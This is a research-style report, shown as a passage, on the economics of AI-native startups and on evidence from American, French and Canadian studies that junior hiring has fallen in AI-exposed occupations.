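The AI-native startup earns a third more revenue per employee but 11% less gross profit. It would need a gross margin above about 56% to earn more of both. The companies in ICONIQ's survey expect to pass that level in 2027.

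Gross margin doesn't include spending on AI that staff use for internal work. The same companies expect this spending to reach 16% of revenue in 2026, up from 11% in 2025. For a startup with $3 million in revenue, 16% is $480,000, enough to pay three people $150,000 each. Conventional startups also buy AI tools, so only the difference in spending matters for the comparison. But even among companies with 50 or fewer employees, 30% spend at least $50,000 a month on tokens for internal use, according to ICONIQ's *AI Economics is a Design Problem*.

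SaaStr's *The execution era of AI* reports that as AI products grow, staff costs fall from 32% to 26% of total costs, while the cost of running the models rises from 20% to 23%. The increase in the models' share therefore offsets only half of the drop in the staff share.

Investors disagree about how much low margins matter. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argues in *Questioning margins is a boring cliche* that low margins today don't mean a business is unsustainable. Prices for older models have fallen steeply, which supports this view. But The Information reports that many developers of AI applications still struggle to match traditional software companies' margins, partly because AI labs can charge far more for each new leading model.

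### Revenue, growth and survival

Direct comparisons of revenue per employee conflict. Seldo writes that AI startups do better than regular ones. But *Beyond Benchmarks 2026* (2026), an analysis of records from thousands of companies by the venture capital firm Emergence, found that non-AI companies still generate more revenue per employee in every segment. Emergence's finding is the stronger evidence because it is based on company records, and a startup investor has little reason to play down AI's benefits. But a company can use AI heavily without selling it, so the finding doesn't rule out gains from using AI at work, such as the higher sales per employee that Gupta and colleagues found at exposed startups.

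AI companies may catch up because they are growing faster. Standard Metrics' *Private Market Report 2025 Year in Review* (2026) uses financial data that more than 10,000 startups share with their investors. Among those with annual revenue of $1 million to $20 million, the median AI company grew by 73% in the year to the end of 2025, compared with 39% for the median non-AI company. If an AI startup began with 20% less revenue per employee than a non-AI startup and both hired at the same rate, the AI startup would close the gap in about a year at those growth rates (0.80 × 1.73 ÷ 1.39 ≈ 1.00).

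That lead may not last. Above $20 million in revenue, the medians were close, at 30% and 27%. In an earlier period, AI companies' advantage disappeared for 18 months, then returned sharply. Standard Metrics thinks this fits waves of spending by business customers better than a lasting advantage in how AI companies work.

Growth figures are also a poor measure of failure, because companies that shut down drop out of the data. AI startups could grow faster and still fail more often, and there is little good evidence on their survival.

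Revenue per employee may become a less reliable measure as more people try to improve it. Many investors and entrepreneurs now judge AI startups by recurring revenue per full-time employee, according to MIT Sloan. Carta's *Startups Raised 70 Percent More Capital but Hired 23 Percent Less* reports that founders are trying to stay small, partly because a high figure helps them raise money. They can improve the figure by making staff more productive, but also by moving work to contractors.

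### An experiment in reorganising work

*Mapping AI into Production* tests productivity more directly, because Kim, Kim and Koning measured revenue instead of valuations. They ran the experiment in autumn 2025 during an online INSEAD programme for founders. Nielsen reports in *Redesigning Workflows for AI* that the median team had four people. About half the startups had launched a product, and a third had revenue.

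Every startup received credits and other tools worth about $25,000. The technical training took three hours a week, and the workshops that differed between the groups took only one. In those workshops, the 260 startups in the control group learned, for example, how to define an ideal customer and test an idea. The 255 in the treatment group saw diagrams of AI-native companies' work before and after AI.

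One case study showed how Gamma lets a single product manager release features that used to need a whole team. The founder of Ryz Labs gave the same product description to several AI coding tools, tested the best version with a user and rebuilt it during the call. Fazeshift used AI to replace the people who moved data between a client's spreadsheets, accounting software and bank. Ranger, which tests software, first did the testing by hand to learn which steps were routine, then automated those steps and put off raising money.

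The researchers wanted to help founders with what they call the mapping problem, which is finding out where in a company AI is useful. People tend to start with familiar tasks, such as drafting emails, but speeding up one task may barely affect the whole process. Nielsen gives the example of a job with ten equally long steps, where doubling the speed of one step saves only 5% of the total time.

The workshops had large effects:

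| Outcome | Treatment group compared with control group |
|---|---|
| Uses found for AI | 8.8 instead of 6.1 (44% more) |
| Tasks completed | 12% more |
| Probability of gaining paying customers | 11 percentage points (18%) higher |
| Revenue | 1.9 times as high |
| Outside capital sought | about $220,000 (39.5%) less |
| Demand for labour | no change |

The extra AI uses were mainly in product development and strategy. The extra tasks were almost all internal, such as writing code or building financial models, while sales outreach and meetings with investors did not increase.

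Because both groups started with similar teams and planned similar hiring, revenue per person probably rose almost as much as revenue. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that American firms using AI more broadly perform better, but it was not an experiment, so the reason may be that successful firms have more money to spend on AI.

### A few startups with very high revenue

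The revenue gains were largest among the top tenth of earners, and the typical startup did not double its revenue. The treatment group doesn't seem to have had a larger share of startups with any revenue. In *The Mapping Problem*, the blogger thinkingaides cites a chart in the paper that puts the share at 46.6%, compared with 48.1% in the control group.

An extreme example shows how this can happen. Suppose that in a group of ten startups, five earn nothing, four earn $5,000 each and one earns $60,000, for total revenue of $80,000. In a second group, the top startup earns $132,000 and the others earn the same as in the first group. The second group's total is $152,000, 1.9 times as much, although only one startup earns more.

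Kim and colleagues also estimate that each additional AI use raised revenue by about 26%, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 452*. This is largely the same result in another form, because 2.7 extra uses at 26% each would multiply revenue by about 1.9. The estimate also depends on the assumption that the workshops raised revenue only by adding AI uses, but they might have helped in other ways, such as teaching founders to test products with customers sooner.

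Clark concludes that AI firms will outcompete non-AI firms, but the experiment didn't compare the two, because the control startups also used AI, in about six ways each. The workshops also combined several lessons, as Nordqvist (2026) points out in *Startups given examples of AI workflows found more uses for the technology*, so the results can't show which one worked.

Startups that found more uses for AI probably used more computing, but the free credits covered at least some of the bill. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the extra revenue would remain if they paid full price. Free computing may also have reduced the capital that founders in both groups thought they needed, which may differ from the amount they eventually raise.

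The startups reported much of the data themselves, and the researchers didn't measure the quality of the work. Thinkingaides raises concerns about cases such as a startup that used an AI agent to plan clinical trials, where misreading official guidance could have serious consequences. Mistakes like that might not affect revenue within ten weeks.

They could affect whether a company survives. The experiment's public plan, *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2025), lists survival six months after the programme as a main outcome. The study's paper is dated 30 March 2026, before those six months were over, so it came too early to report that result.

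### What the experiment leaves open about juniors

Kim and colleagues planned to measure demand for labour by the skills startups expected to look for, and their study plan doesn't mention seniority. In the paper, they sorted planned hires by function and counted engineering, AI, product and design jobs as technical, so a plan to hire a recent graduate as an engineer would count the same as a plan to hire a veteran. Nielsen writes that the workforce was the same in both groups, but the result is about hiring plans, not the people the startups employed.

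The median startup had a team of four, so many probably had no junior employees to replace. According to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, one startup in the treatment group built an AI system without hiring technical staff, used it to check compliance and price bids, and went from no revenue to $40,000 during the programme. That isn't enough to pay a full-time engineer for a year, so the startup might not have hired one anyway. Another founder, quoted by Clark, said AI had produced in a few hours what used to cost $1,000 from an outside development team, so the work it replaced was a contractor's rather than a junior employee's.

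## Do more startups make up for smaller teams, and who gets the jobs?

Kim and Koning caution that smaller teams at individual firms need not reduce employment across the economy, HCAMag reports. A company that needs fewer people is cheaper to start, so more people may start one. The most detailed American evidence comes from Bena and colleagues. They found more startups in industries more exposed to AI, and probably more jobs at very young firms, but they didn't measure how many of those jobs were entry-level.

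### How many extra startups would be enough?

If the average team shrinks by a fraction d, the number of startups has to grow by

1 / (1 − d) − 1

to keep total employment level. With teams 25% smaller, that is 1/0.75 − 1, or a third more startups. For example, 100 startups with 20 employees each provide 2,000 jobs, and it takes about 133 startups with 15 employees each to match them.

If each AI-native startup has about 36% fewer entry-level workers, as in the earlier illustration, it takes about 56% more startups to keep the number of entry-level jobs the same. A third more startups would restore total employment but still leave about 15% fewer entry-level jobs.

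| Scenario | Extra startups needed for all jobs | Extra startups needed for entry-level jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Every startup is AI-native, with a team 25% smaller | 33% | 56% |
| Every startup is AI-native, with a team 12% smaller | 14% | 33% |
| 34% of startups are AI-native, with teams 25% smaller | 9% | 14% |

The last row is closest to Y Combinator's batches from 2020 to 2024, when about a third of startups had an AI tag. The first row shows what would happen if they all became AI-native.

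The size of the extra startups matters as much as their number. In the example of 100 startups, switching to AI-native teams removes 500 jobs. Replacing them would take about 33 new startups with 15 people each, or 250 with two people each. Many of the people in two-person startups would be founders, so those startups might create no entry-level jobs. New startups can also take customers from existing companies, which may then cut jobs.

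Buteau raises the more optimistic possibility of a Jevons paradox, named after the economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. If companies become much cheaper to start, their number could grow fast enough to raise total demand for technical workers, even though each team is small. Juniors would benefit only if these companies hired enough of them.

### How Bena and colleagues measured exposure

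To find out whether AI has increased the number of startups, Bena and colleagues first identified the industries it affects most. They used the Anthropic Economic Index, which is based on millions of conversations with Anthropic's AI model Claude. The index gives the share of conversations that involve each of about 19,000 work tasks. In December 2024, the most common task was modifying existing software, at 6.65%. Treating wounds accounted for 0.002%.

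The researchers combined the tasks into a score for each of 923 occupations. Computer programmers score 0.59, tutors 0.12 and roofers 0.0001. An industry's exposure is the average score of its workers:

exposure = Σ (share of workers in occupation × score of occupation)

If a tenth of an industry's workers are programmers and the rest have scores near zero, its exposure is about 0.06. Exposure is 0.12 for software publishers and 0.0008 for coal mines.

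This measure is based on what people use AI for, while many others rely on experts' guesses about what it could do. Early Claude users were unusually keen on technology, but Bena and colleagues got similar results with data from Microsoft's Copilot.

A bigger weakness is how the study groups industries. It compares industries with above-median exposure to the rest, and the median is only about 0.004, close to the score for car dealers. The "exposed" half therefore includes industries that hardly use AI as well as software publishers, whose exposure is 30 times the median. This probably makes the effect on the most exposed industries look smaller than it is.

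### More startups, with smaller teams

Bena and colleagues used difference-in-differences, as Gupta and colleagues did, but compared industries instead of existing startups. They used several datasets because no single one covered everything they wanted to know.

| Outcome | Source | Change in exposed industries relative to others |
|---|---|---|
| Applications to register a business | Census Bureau | 3.8% more |
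| New businesses expected to hire within two years | Census Bureau projections | about 6% more |
| New firms | Data Axle, a commercial business directory | over 20% more |
| Team size at the end of the founding year | Crunchbase and LinkedIn | nearly 25% smaller |
| Employment at firms less than two years old | Government workforce statistics | 7.4% higher |
| Average monthly earnings at those firms | Government workforce statistics | about 5% higher |

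The paper's main result, a 20% increase in startup formation, is imprecise, with a margin of error running from about 4% to 47%. The Census Bureau's figures show a much smaller increase, partly because they are grouped into only about 20 broad sectors that each mix exposed and unexposed industries.

The number of new firms with up to three employees rose by about 20%, while the number of larger ones didn't clearly change. Among startups listed on Crunchbase, those in exposed categories had about one fewer person at the end of their first year, compared with an average of 4.6. They also employed people in fewer occupations, and one-person startups became more common.

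The 25% drop in team size covers new startups in exposed categories, whether or not they used AI. It matches Kim and Koning's figure only by coincidence.

Several explanations other than AI seem unlikely. The results held when Bena and colleagues allowed industries with different rates of pandemic closures to follow separate trends, which suggests that recovery from the pandemic doesn't explain them. Founders in exposed industries also became more likely to come from fast-growing employers and no more likely to come from shrinking ones, which suggests that they weren't laid-off technology workers starting companies for lack of a better option.

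### Two kinds of AI startup

Bena and colleagues also checked whether the new startups used AI. They use "AI-native" for startups that sell AI products and "AI-enabled" for those that use AI internally.

The study used a language model to identify AI-native startups from company websites, Crunchbase profiles and search results. The model classified 15.6% of the 21,510 startups with enough information as AI-native, including 42.8% of those founded in 2023 or later. The web search for internal AI use found evidence at about 1,250 of the 9,400 startups it covered.

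Both kinds of startup became more common after 2022, especially in the categories most exposed to AI, which makes it more likely that AI is behind the growth. The increase was steeper for AI-native startups, so AI seems to be creating new things to sell as well as making companies cheaper to run.

Only 1.3% of the AI-native startups develop core models, infrastructure or data, while 57% make products for a specific industry or type of work. About 95% depend at least partly on other companies' AI models. A founder can therefore start an AI company without paying to train a model, but the few companies that supply these models could raise prices or restrict access.

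### More jobs at very young firms

Bena and colleagues found that employment rose by 7.4% at firms less than two years old, even though 20% more startups with 25% fewer people in each would imply a fall of about 10% (1.20 × 0.75 = 0.90). The results differ because Crunchbase mainly covers technology startups, whose teams shrank a lot, while the employment figure covers young employers of every kind. If the number of those employers also grew by 20%, their average size would have fallen by only about 10%.

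The 7.4% employment gain at very young firms is less certain than the growth in startups. It is statistically significant only at the 10% level, and its margin of error runs from a 1% fall to a 17% rise. Because these firms employ roughly 4% of workers in the data, the gain adds only about 0.3% to total employment in exposed industries. Older firms in those industries showed no clear change in employment, so there is no sign that the new firms simply took jobs from them.

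The evidence on pay is stronger. Average monthly earnings at very young firms rose by about $222, from around $4,600. Bena and colleagues see this as a sign that startups want more workers, which seems plausible. But average pay also rises if companies hire fewer low-paid workers. If entry-level staff earn $3,000 a month less than their colleagues, a drop of about seven percentage points in their share of the workforce would produce the whole increase without anyone getting a raise.

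Esposito and Zhang looked for the same job growth in more recent data and didn't find it. In *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026), they used government data on 72 industries up to the first quarter of 2026. Since late 2022, industries more exposed to language models had not gained more jobs from newly opened workplaces than less exposed industries in the same sector, and had not clearly lost more jobs at existing workplaces.

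Part of the disagreement may come from definitions, because a newly opened workplace can be a new branch of an old company. Esposito and Zhang also expect jobs to appear late, since a founder may register a company, build a product alone and hire the first employee a year or two later. They point to the computing era, when firms founded from 1978 onwards took until 1998 to account for 42% of American payroll jobs. But they acknowledge that the data would look the same if AI had no effect on employment.

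Both results are compatible with Gupta and colleagues' finding of a near-zero effect on total startup employment. Together, the studies make a large overall loss of startup jobs unlikely so far, but the evidence for a gain is weak.

### Do the new jobs include juniors?

Bena and colleagues don't show who gets the jobs, because they didn't measure the seniority of startups' staff. They used Revelio's seven seniority levels only for the jobs founders held before starting their companies.

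Junior jobs can fall even when total employment rises. If employment at young firms grows by 7.4% while the entry-level share falls by 15%, the number of entry-level jobs falls by about 9% (1.074 × 0.85 = 0.91).

Software developers rose from 6.6% of startup staff to 11.3%, while the shares of chief executives, marketing managers and operations managers fell the most. That could be good news for junior programmers, but the occupation includes developers at every level of experience. In their conclusion, Bena and colleagues stress the importance of prior experience and suggest training programmes for new graduates affected by AI. They evidently don't expect the growth in startups to solve the problem by itself.

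### Who works at AI-native startups

Kim and Koning also find that people who work at AI-native startups are more concentrated in Silicon Valley and more likely to be men than staff at other startups. Burleigh reports that they more often have advanced degrees and tend to come from more prestigious universities and employers. The Next Web concludes that AI is concentrating opportunity instead of democratising it.

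This seems to contradict Bena and colleagues, who found that new firms are spreading out. After 2022, firms in exposed industries started up in more counties, and their concentration across counties fell by over 16% relative to other industries. The number of new firms in exposed industries rose by about 25% in states outside California, Massachusetts and New York, the three main centres of venture capital, but didn't change in those three. Founders may need local investors less if AI lets them start with fewer staff, and local specialists less if AI can provide some of the expertise.

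Both findings can be true because the two studies cover different companies. Kim and Koning study startups that won venture capital, while the other study's location data cover new single-location firms of all kinds, including many that will never seek it. Suppose a country has 10,000 new firms a year, 1,000 of them in venture-capital hubs. If AI adds 2,000 firms elsewhere, the hubs' share falls from 10% to about 8%, but venture-backed AI startups could still cluster in the hubs more than other venture-backed startups do.

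Kim and Koning's profile also can't show whether AI changed who gets hired or whether AI startups attract the people who already dominated software. Bena and colleagues track changes over time, though only for founders. Before generative AI spread, founders in exposed categories were already about eight percentage points more likely to be male, and the gap didn't clearly change afterwards. This suggests the shortage of women at AI-native startups is at least partly inherited from the technology industry.

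The findings on education are harder to reconcile. Founders in exposed categories became slightly less likely to have graduate degrees, while staff at AI-native startups are more likely to have advanced ones. AI may make credentials less important for starting a company but not for getting hired by one. Founders can register a business without anyone approving their CV, but investors and employers have to choose among many applicants, and a famous university or previous employer is an easy way to narrow the list.

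### Does AI spread opportunity or concentrate it?

Kim and Koning warn that if AI speeds up learning for those who use it, "differential adoption rates may translate into widening performance ...". If two founders start out equally productive, and one improves by 30% a year with AI while the other improves by 10%, the first will be 65% more productive after three years. A similar gap could open between two employees. People at well-connected startups are likely to learn about new tools first.

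However, the gap might not last if the skills are easy to teach. In Kim and Koning's experiment with 515 startups, one hour of workshops a week helped founders find many more uses for AI.

BNP Paribas Fortis, in its summary of Kim and Koning's paper, argues that AI can widen opportunity by lowering the cost of starting a company. A founder who can't afford a programmer, a designer and a lawyer can now get some of their work from AI. Research from China supports this argument. In *AI as "Co-founder"*, Cai, Gu and colleagues (2025) studied more than 12 million firms registered between 2021 and 2024. They divided the country into areas of about five square kilometres and compared those where someone had filed an AI patent in the 2010s with other areas of the same city.

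After ChatGPT's release, areas with AI patents each gained about five more new firms per quarter than other areas. That added up to about 51,000 extra firms a quarter, or 6% of all new firms in China. Small firms accounted for the entire increase, while fewer large ones opened. The share of founders who had recently started another company fell, so many of the new founders were probably first-time entrepreneurs.

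But the boom happened where people already knew about AI, and areas with many patents of other kinds saw no comparable increase. Cai and colleagues found that AI opened entrepreneurship to less experienced people, but mainly in places that already had an advantage.

*How Founder Expertise Shapes the Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study of digital startups, found a similar split between starting a company and raising money for it. AI increased new launches most among founders without managerial experience or education, but it increased the chance of raising venture capital most for founders with a technical background.

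Most of the evidence suggests that AI lets a wider range of people start companies, while investors' money and jobs at the companies they fund still go disproportionately to people with technical skills and strong credentials. For a graduate looking for work, who gets the funding and jobs matters more than who can start a company, because a one-person company doesn't hire anyone.

### Could young people start companies instead?

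Some young people avoid the shortage of junior jobs by becoming founders. O'Donoghue reports in *Why does it feel like everyone under 30 is becoming a founder?* that the median age of a Y Combinator founder has fallen from 30 in 2022 to 24, and that the number of accepted applicants aged 18 to 22 more than doubled in a year. She suggests that AI gives inexperienced people basic skills in coding, writing and marketing, while a cooling job market makes ordinary jobs harder to get.

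The most successful AI founders seem to be getting younger too. Founded's *The average billion dollar AI founder is now just 29 years old* cites figures from the venture capital firm Antler showing that the average age of founders of AI startups worth more than $1 billion fell from about 40 in 2021 to about 29 in 2024. Such companies are rare, though, so this is weak evidence about a typical graduate's prospects.

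Other investors see the opposite trend. Tunguz, who writes about venture capital, reports that the average age of founders raising money rises by six months every year. One reason is that many founders of AI labs have doctorates and industry experience. Zhou and Cohen (2025) argue in *From Dorm Rooms to Boardrooms* that this is a good time for young founders, but note that founders of the fastest-growing startups have been 45 on average. Y Combinator invests very early and may attract younger people than investors who want to see customers first.

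Bena and colleagues' data also suggest that the typical new founder is not a recent graduate. Founders had worked for 15 years on average, and this didn't fall in exposed industries after 2022. Founders in those industries were less likely than earlier ones to have been managers, but their previous pay was no lower. They seem to be experienced specialists who saw an opportunity. The finding that layoffs didn't push people into founding companies may therefore not apply to graduates who can't find a first job.

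Young founders also make the entry-level share harder to interpret. Revelio may rate a 22-year-old chief executive well above entry level. If that person would otherwise have taken a junior job at another startup, the measured share of entry-level workers falls even though nobody is out of work. But founding a startup is riskier than taking a salaried job, and a founder with no senior colleagues misses much of the training a first job provides.

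## Are junior jobs shrinking outside these startups?

In the United States, employment of young people has fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI, while older workers in the same occupations have largely kept their jobs. Large studies from Stanford and Harvard find that employers reduced their junior staff mainly by hiring less, and French data show a similar drop in hiring. It is much less certain how much of the decline AI has caused. A Canadian study found little sign of an effect, and in the American data the link to AI exposure weakens when researchers account for education.

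### A 19% gap among young workers

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) released the Stanford study *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* in August 2025 and have since revised it. The study uses anonymous records from the payroll company ADP. The latest version covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees at firms that remained in the data from January 2021 to June 2026.

The researchers sort occupations into five groups by AI exposure and track how many people aged 22 to 25 work in each. Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, that number fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. If both sets of occupations had started with 100 young workers, the more exposed set would now have 89, which is 19% fewer than the other set's 110. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the researchers' summary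 of the update, highlights this gap.

Like Kim and Koning's 15%, the 19% figure is easy to misread. Young people lost about 11% of their jobs in exposed occupations, and the rest of the gap comes from growth elsewhere. The study also sorts workers by age instead of rank.

The headline figure has risen with each major version, from 13% to 16% in November 2025 and then to 19%, but the first two figures came from a regression that adjusted for shocks to individual firms, while the latest is a simple comparison. By the simple measure, the gap was already 15% in July 2025, so it has widened by four percentage points in about a year, rather than the six you get by comparing 13% with 19%.

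In late 2022, the two most exposed groups of occupations employed 57% of workers aged 22 to 25. Employment of these young workers in those occupations then fell by 11%, which removed about 6% of all jobs held by the age group. Growth in less exposed occupations replaced roughly two thirds of those jobs, so the age group's total employment fell by only about 2%. But employment grew in every older age group, by as much as 11% among people aged 35 to 40. Across all ages, employment rose by about 4% even in the most exposed group of occupations, compared with 6% overall, so there is no sign of mass job losses.

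The decline is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, measured this with the Anthropic Economic Index, which records whether Claude's users delegate a task or work on it with the AI. In occupations one standard deviation higher on delegated use, employment growth was about 10% weaker among 22- to 25-year-olds and about 4% weaker among those aged 26 to 30. The difference was close to zero for workers over 40. Collaborative use had no clear link to employment among young people and a slightly positive link to employment among workers over 40.

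This fits Ide and Talamàs's distinction between AI that works alone and AI that advises. It is also harder to explain by a general slump, because there is no obvious reason a slump wouldn't also affect the occupations where people use AI as a collaborator.

### Fewer hires, not more departures

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that both hiring and departures have slowed since 2022. Young workers' departure rates fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in those with little exposure, so departures can't explain the gap. Differences in hiring can explain it, because young people's hiring rates in the two groups diverged after 2022.

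The burden therefore falls mostly on people trying to get hired. Most people who already have jobs have kept them, and their pay has changed little. Starting salaries for young recruits show no obvious relationship with AI exposure, although the data exclude bonuses and shares.

The Harvard study, *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025), reaches the same conclusion by comparing companies instead of occupations. It uses Revelio's online profiles, as Kim and Koning do. The May 2026 version covers 281,111 American firms and counts workers in the lowest two of Revelio's seven seniority levels as junior.

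To find out which firms had adopted generative AI, the researchers searched almost 200 million job postings for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "LLM". About 603,000 postings contained at least one. From these, a language model picked out about 132,000 postings for someone to bring generative AI into the company's own work. The researchers call these jobs "GenAI integrators" and treat any firm that posted at least one by March 2025 as an adopter.

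That makes 10,433 adopters, or 3.7% of the firms. They average 546 employees, compared with 108 at the other firms, and employ about 16% of the workers in the data. The method misses companies where staff use AI without a formal project. Those companies end up in the comparison group, which probably makes the measured effect too small.

Junior employment at adopters and other firms followed similar paths from 2015 to 2022. It then fell at the adopters, and after six quarters it was about 9% lower than expected from the trend at other firms. Senior employment continued to grow. The researchers also found a junior decline of about 9% when they compared juniors with seniors inside the same firm. That comparison removes the effect of anything that affects both groups equally, such as a bad year for sales.

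Hosseini and Lichtinger also found that within adopting firms, junior employment fell by about 7% in highly exposed occupations relative to less exposed ones. The overall decline was largest among juniors from mid-ranking universities and smaller among those from the most and least prestigious ones.

### How large was the drop in junior hiring?

Published figures for the Harvard study differ widely. A summary of an earlier version, listed under Lichtinger and Maasoum (2025), gives a 7.7% or 12% decline in junior employment, depending on the method, and a 22% drop in junior hiring. The 2026 version puts the drop in hiring at about 80%.

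The 80% figure is misleading. The researchers estimate that each adopter hired four fewer juniors per quarter than expected, and they divide this by an average of 5.06. But that appears to be the average for all firms, most of which are much smaller than the adopters. The paper also reports that adopters hire about 30 people per quarter, roughly half of them junior. Four fewer out of 15 is a drop of about 27%, close to the earlier estimate.

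The smaller figure also fits the change in employment. Adopters had about one fewer junior departure per quarter than expected, which offset a quarter of the missing hires, and promotions rose too little to matter. That leaves a net loss of about 2.9 juniors per quarter, or about 17 over six quarters. An average adopter has roughly 226 juniors (41% of 546), so losing 17 is a decline of about 8%, close to the measured 9%.

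At the startups Gupta and colleagues studied, by contrast, teams shrank through departures. Company size may explain part of the difference. The average adopter in the Harvard study loses about 12 juniors every quarter, so it can shrink its junior staff quickly by not replacing them. A startup with ten employees and a departure rate of 5.8% per quarter loses one person about every five months, so it can't shrink quickly just by waiting for people to leave.

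Job postings are a third measure, after hires and employment. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that adopters posted fewer jobs from early 2023, which suggests that they wanted fewer workers and hadn't simply run out of applicants. The data don't show how much of the drop was in junior postings. Tasks that AI can do also became less common in adopters' junior postings, but not in their senior ones.

Postings are a weaker measure than payroll records because an employer can advertise one job and hire five people, or nobody. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also cite research suggesting that AI leads employers to post more jobs they have less intention of filling.

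### Did the decline start too early?

Junior employment at the adopters began to fall in the first quarter of 2023, within months of ChatGPT's release. Few large companies could have automated much work by then, and most of the adopters hadn't yet posted an integrator job. About 400 firms a month posted their first one during 2024, and more did so in early 2025, so nearly six in ten adopters posted their first after 2023.

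Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that companies cut hiring because they expected AI to take over junior work. This could make sense even before the technology was ready, because not hiring someone is cheaper than dismissing them later. Mentions of AI in calls with investors tripled between late 2022 and the second quarter of 2023, which shows that managers were paying attention. If companies expected too much of AI, the decline in hiring could be temporary.

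Adopters may also differ from other firms in ways that began to matter in 2023. When the researchers measured the effect from each firm's first integrator posting, junior employment was stable for the two years before the posting, began to fall about two quarters after it and was 8% lower after two years. This supports a link with adoption itself. But a company may post an integrator job as part of a wider reorganisation that would have reduced junior hiring anyway.

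The Harvard data also show how single-moment comparisons like Kim and Koning's can mislead. From 2015 to 2025, juniors averaged 41% of staff at adopters and 55% at other firms, a relative difference of 25%. Most of those years came before ChatGPT, so adopters must have had a smaller share of juniors long before they could use it. Kim and Koning's industry-cohort comparison removes some differences of this kind, but AI-native startups have no earlier staffing records to show how many remain.

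### France and Canada

The French evidence agrees with the American evidence on hiring but shows no effect on total employment. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues for France's central bank, found that young people's hires on permanent contracts had fallen more since late 2022 in occupations where AI can do or assist with many tasks. Fewer contracts had also ended. Total employment at companies that reported intensive AI use didn't differ significantly from that at other companies.

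Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026) describes a study of more than 1,500 occupations. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reports a decline of 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. Junior hiring in office jobs fell by 28%, according to Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026).

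These are declines in hiring, and employment can fall much less. Suppose a company has 100 young employees, and each year 25 leave and 25 join. If hiring falls by 28%, only 18 join. If departures also fall to 20, the company still has 98 young employees at the end of the year, even though people looking for a first job have far fewer openings.

France's statistics office, Insee (2026), reports that employment in computer programming has fallen over the past two years in both France and the United States, apparently mostly among young entrants. The industry's output has kept rising, so weak demand for software is probably not the only reason. In Britain, studies cited by SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, found similar effects on the hiring of young people in jobs exposed to AI.

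Canada is the main exception. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, as MoneySense reported in *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Hiring of young people had also fallen in jobs with little AI exposure, which suggests a wider problem. The Bank of Canada takes a similar view in *Les premiers signes d’un ajustement du marché du travail canadien à l’IA*, but sees hints that some people find it harder to get work in the most exposed occupations.

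The Canadian result doesn't rule out an AI effect in a few occupations. If a weak economy cuts hiring of young people by 20% everywhere, and AI cuts it by another 5% in exposed jobs, the economy will account for most of the decline. The smaller AI effect could be hard to detect, especially if it is limited to the most exposed occupations.

### A smaller gap in official surveys

The Stanford researchers' own comparison with the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households, is the most serious challenge to the size of their estimate. In the payroll data, young people's employment grew 13 percentage points less in the most exposed group of occupations than in the least exposed group between 2022 and 2024. In the survey, it grew only about two points less, with a margin of error running from 5.5 points less to about one point more.

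The two sources give very similar results for professional, information and financial services, with a gap of 23 points in the payroll data and 21 in the survey. They differ mainly on education, health and public administration. In those industries, the payroll data show slightly weaker growth in exposed jobs, while the survey shows much stronger growth.

Part of the disagreement may come from the survey. The Census Bureau changed how it estimates immigration, which altered the survey's weights, the number of people each respondent represents. Without those weights, the survey's gap roughly doubles, but only to about five points. The Stanford sample, drawn from ADP's customers, also has too many large firms, manufacturers and AI-exposed jobs to represent the whole economy.

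There is good evidence of a large decline in junior jobs in white-collar industries, but only weak evidence of one across the whole economy. The startups Kim and Koning studied compete for workers mostly in white-collar industries. A graduate who wants to work in software or finance faces a different job market from one who wants to teach, even if AI can help with many tasks in both jobs.

Studies of unemployment have found even less. Noahpinion's *AI and jobs, again* describes a 2025 study by Eckhardt and Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, an American think tank. They compared unemployment among workers more and less exposed to AI, using five measures of exposure. Three measures showed no detectable difference, and the other two showed a difference of 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points.

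That result is compatible with a decline in junior hiring. Young workers are a small part of the workforce, less than 10% in the ADP sample, so even a large change among them barely moves an average for all ages. Unemployment figures also count a graduate who wanted to be a programmer but took a job in a shop as employed. The European Central Bank's *AI and the US Labour Market* describes AI's effect on total American employment as muted so far, but reports growing evidence of harm to junior workers in highly exposed occupations.

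### Interest rates, the pandemic boom and remote work

Fortune (2026) reports that critics, including economists at Google, responded to the Stanford paper as soon as it appeared. The main difficulty is that several other things happened around the time of ChatGPT's release. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested some of these by comparing occupations that were similar in other ways. The table shows how much less young people's employment grew in the most exposed group of occupations than in the least exposed from November 2022 to June 2026. It uses firms that had been in the data since 2018.

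| What the comparison accounts for | Gap for ages 22 to 25 |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 points |
| Whether people can do the job from home | 17.3 points |
| How often job postings offer remote work | 15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 points (weakly significant) |
| Interest rates, remote postings and degrees together | 8.0 points (could be zero) |

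**Interest rates.** American interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. Higher rates make borrowing more expensive, and companies often respond by hiring less. But the occupations most sensitive to rates tend to be in fields such as construction, where AI does little. The gap has also continued to widen long after rates peaked. However, this sensitivity is measured from rate changes before 2020, which mainly affected companies that make goods, so it may understate how much the 2022 increases hurt office work.

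Hosseini and Lichtinger tested the same explanation on companies by examining how firms responded to unexpected changes in interest rates between 2015 and 2021. Firms that later adopted AI didn't cut junior staff more than others after a rate increase, so there is little reason to think they were unusually vulnerable to higher rates in 2022.

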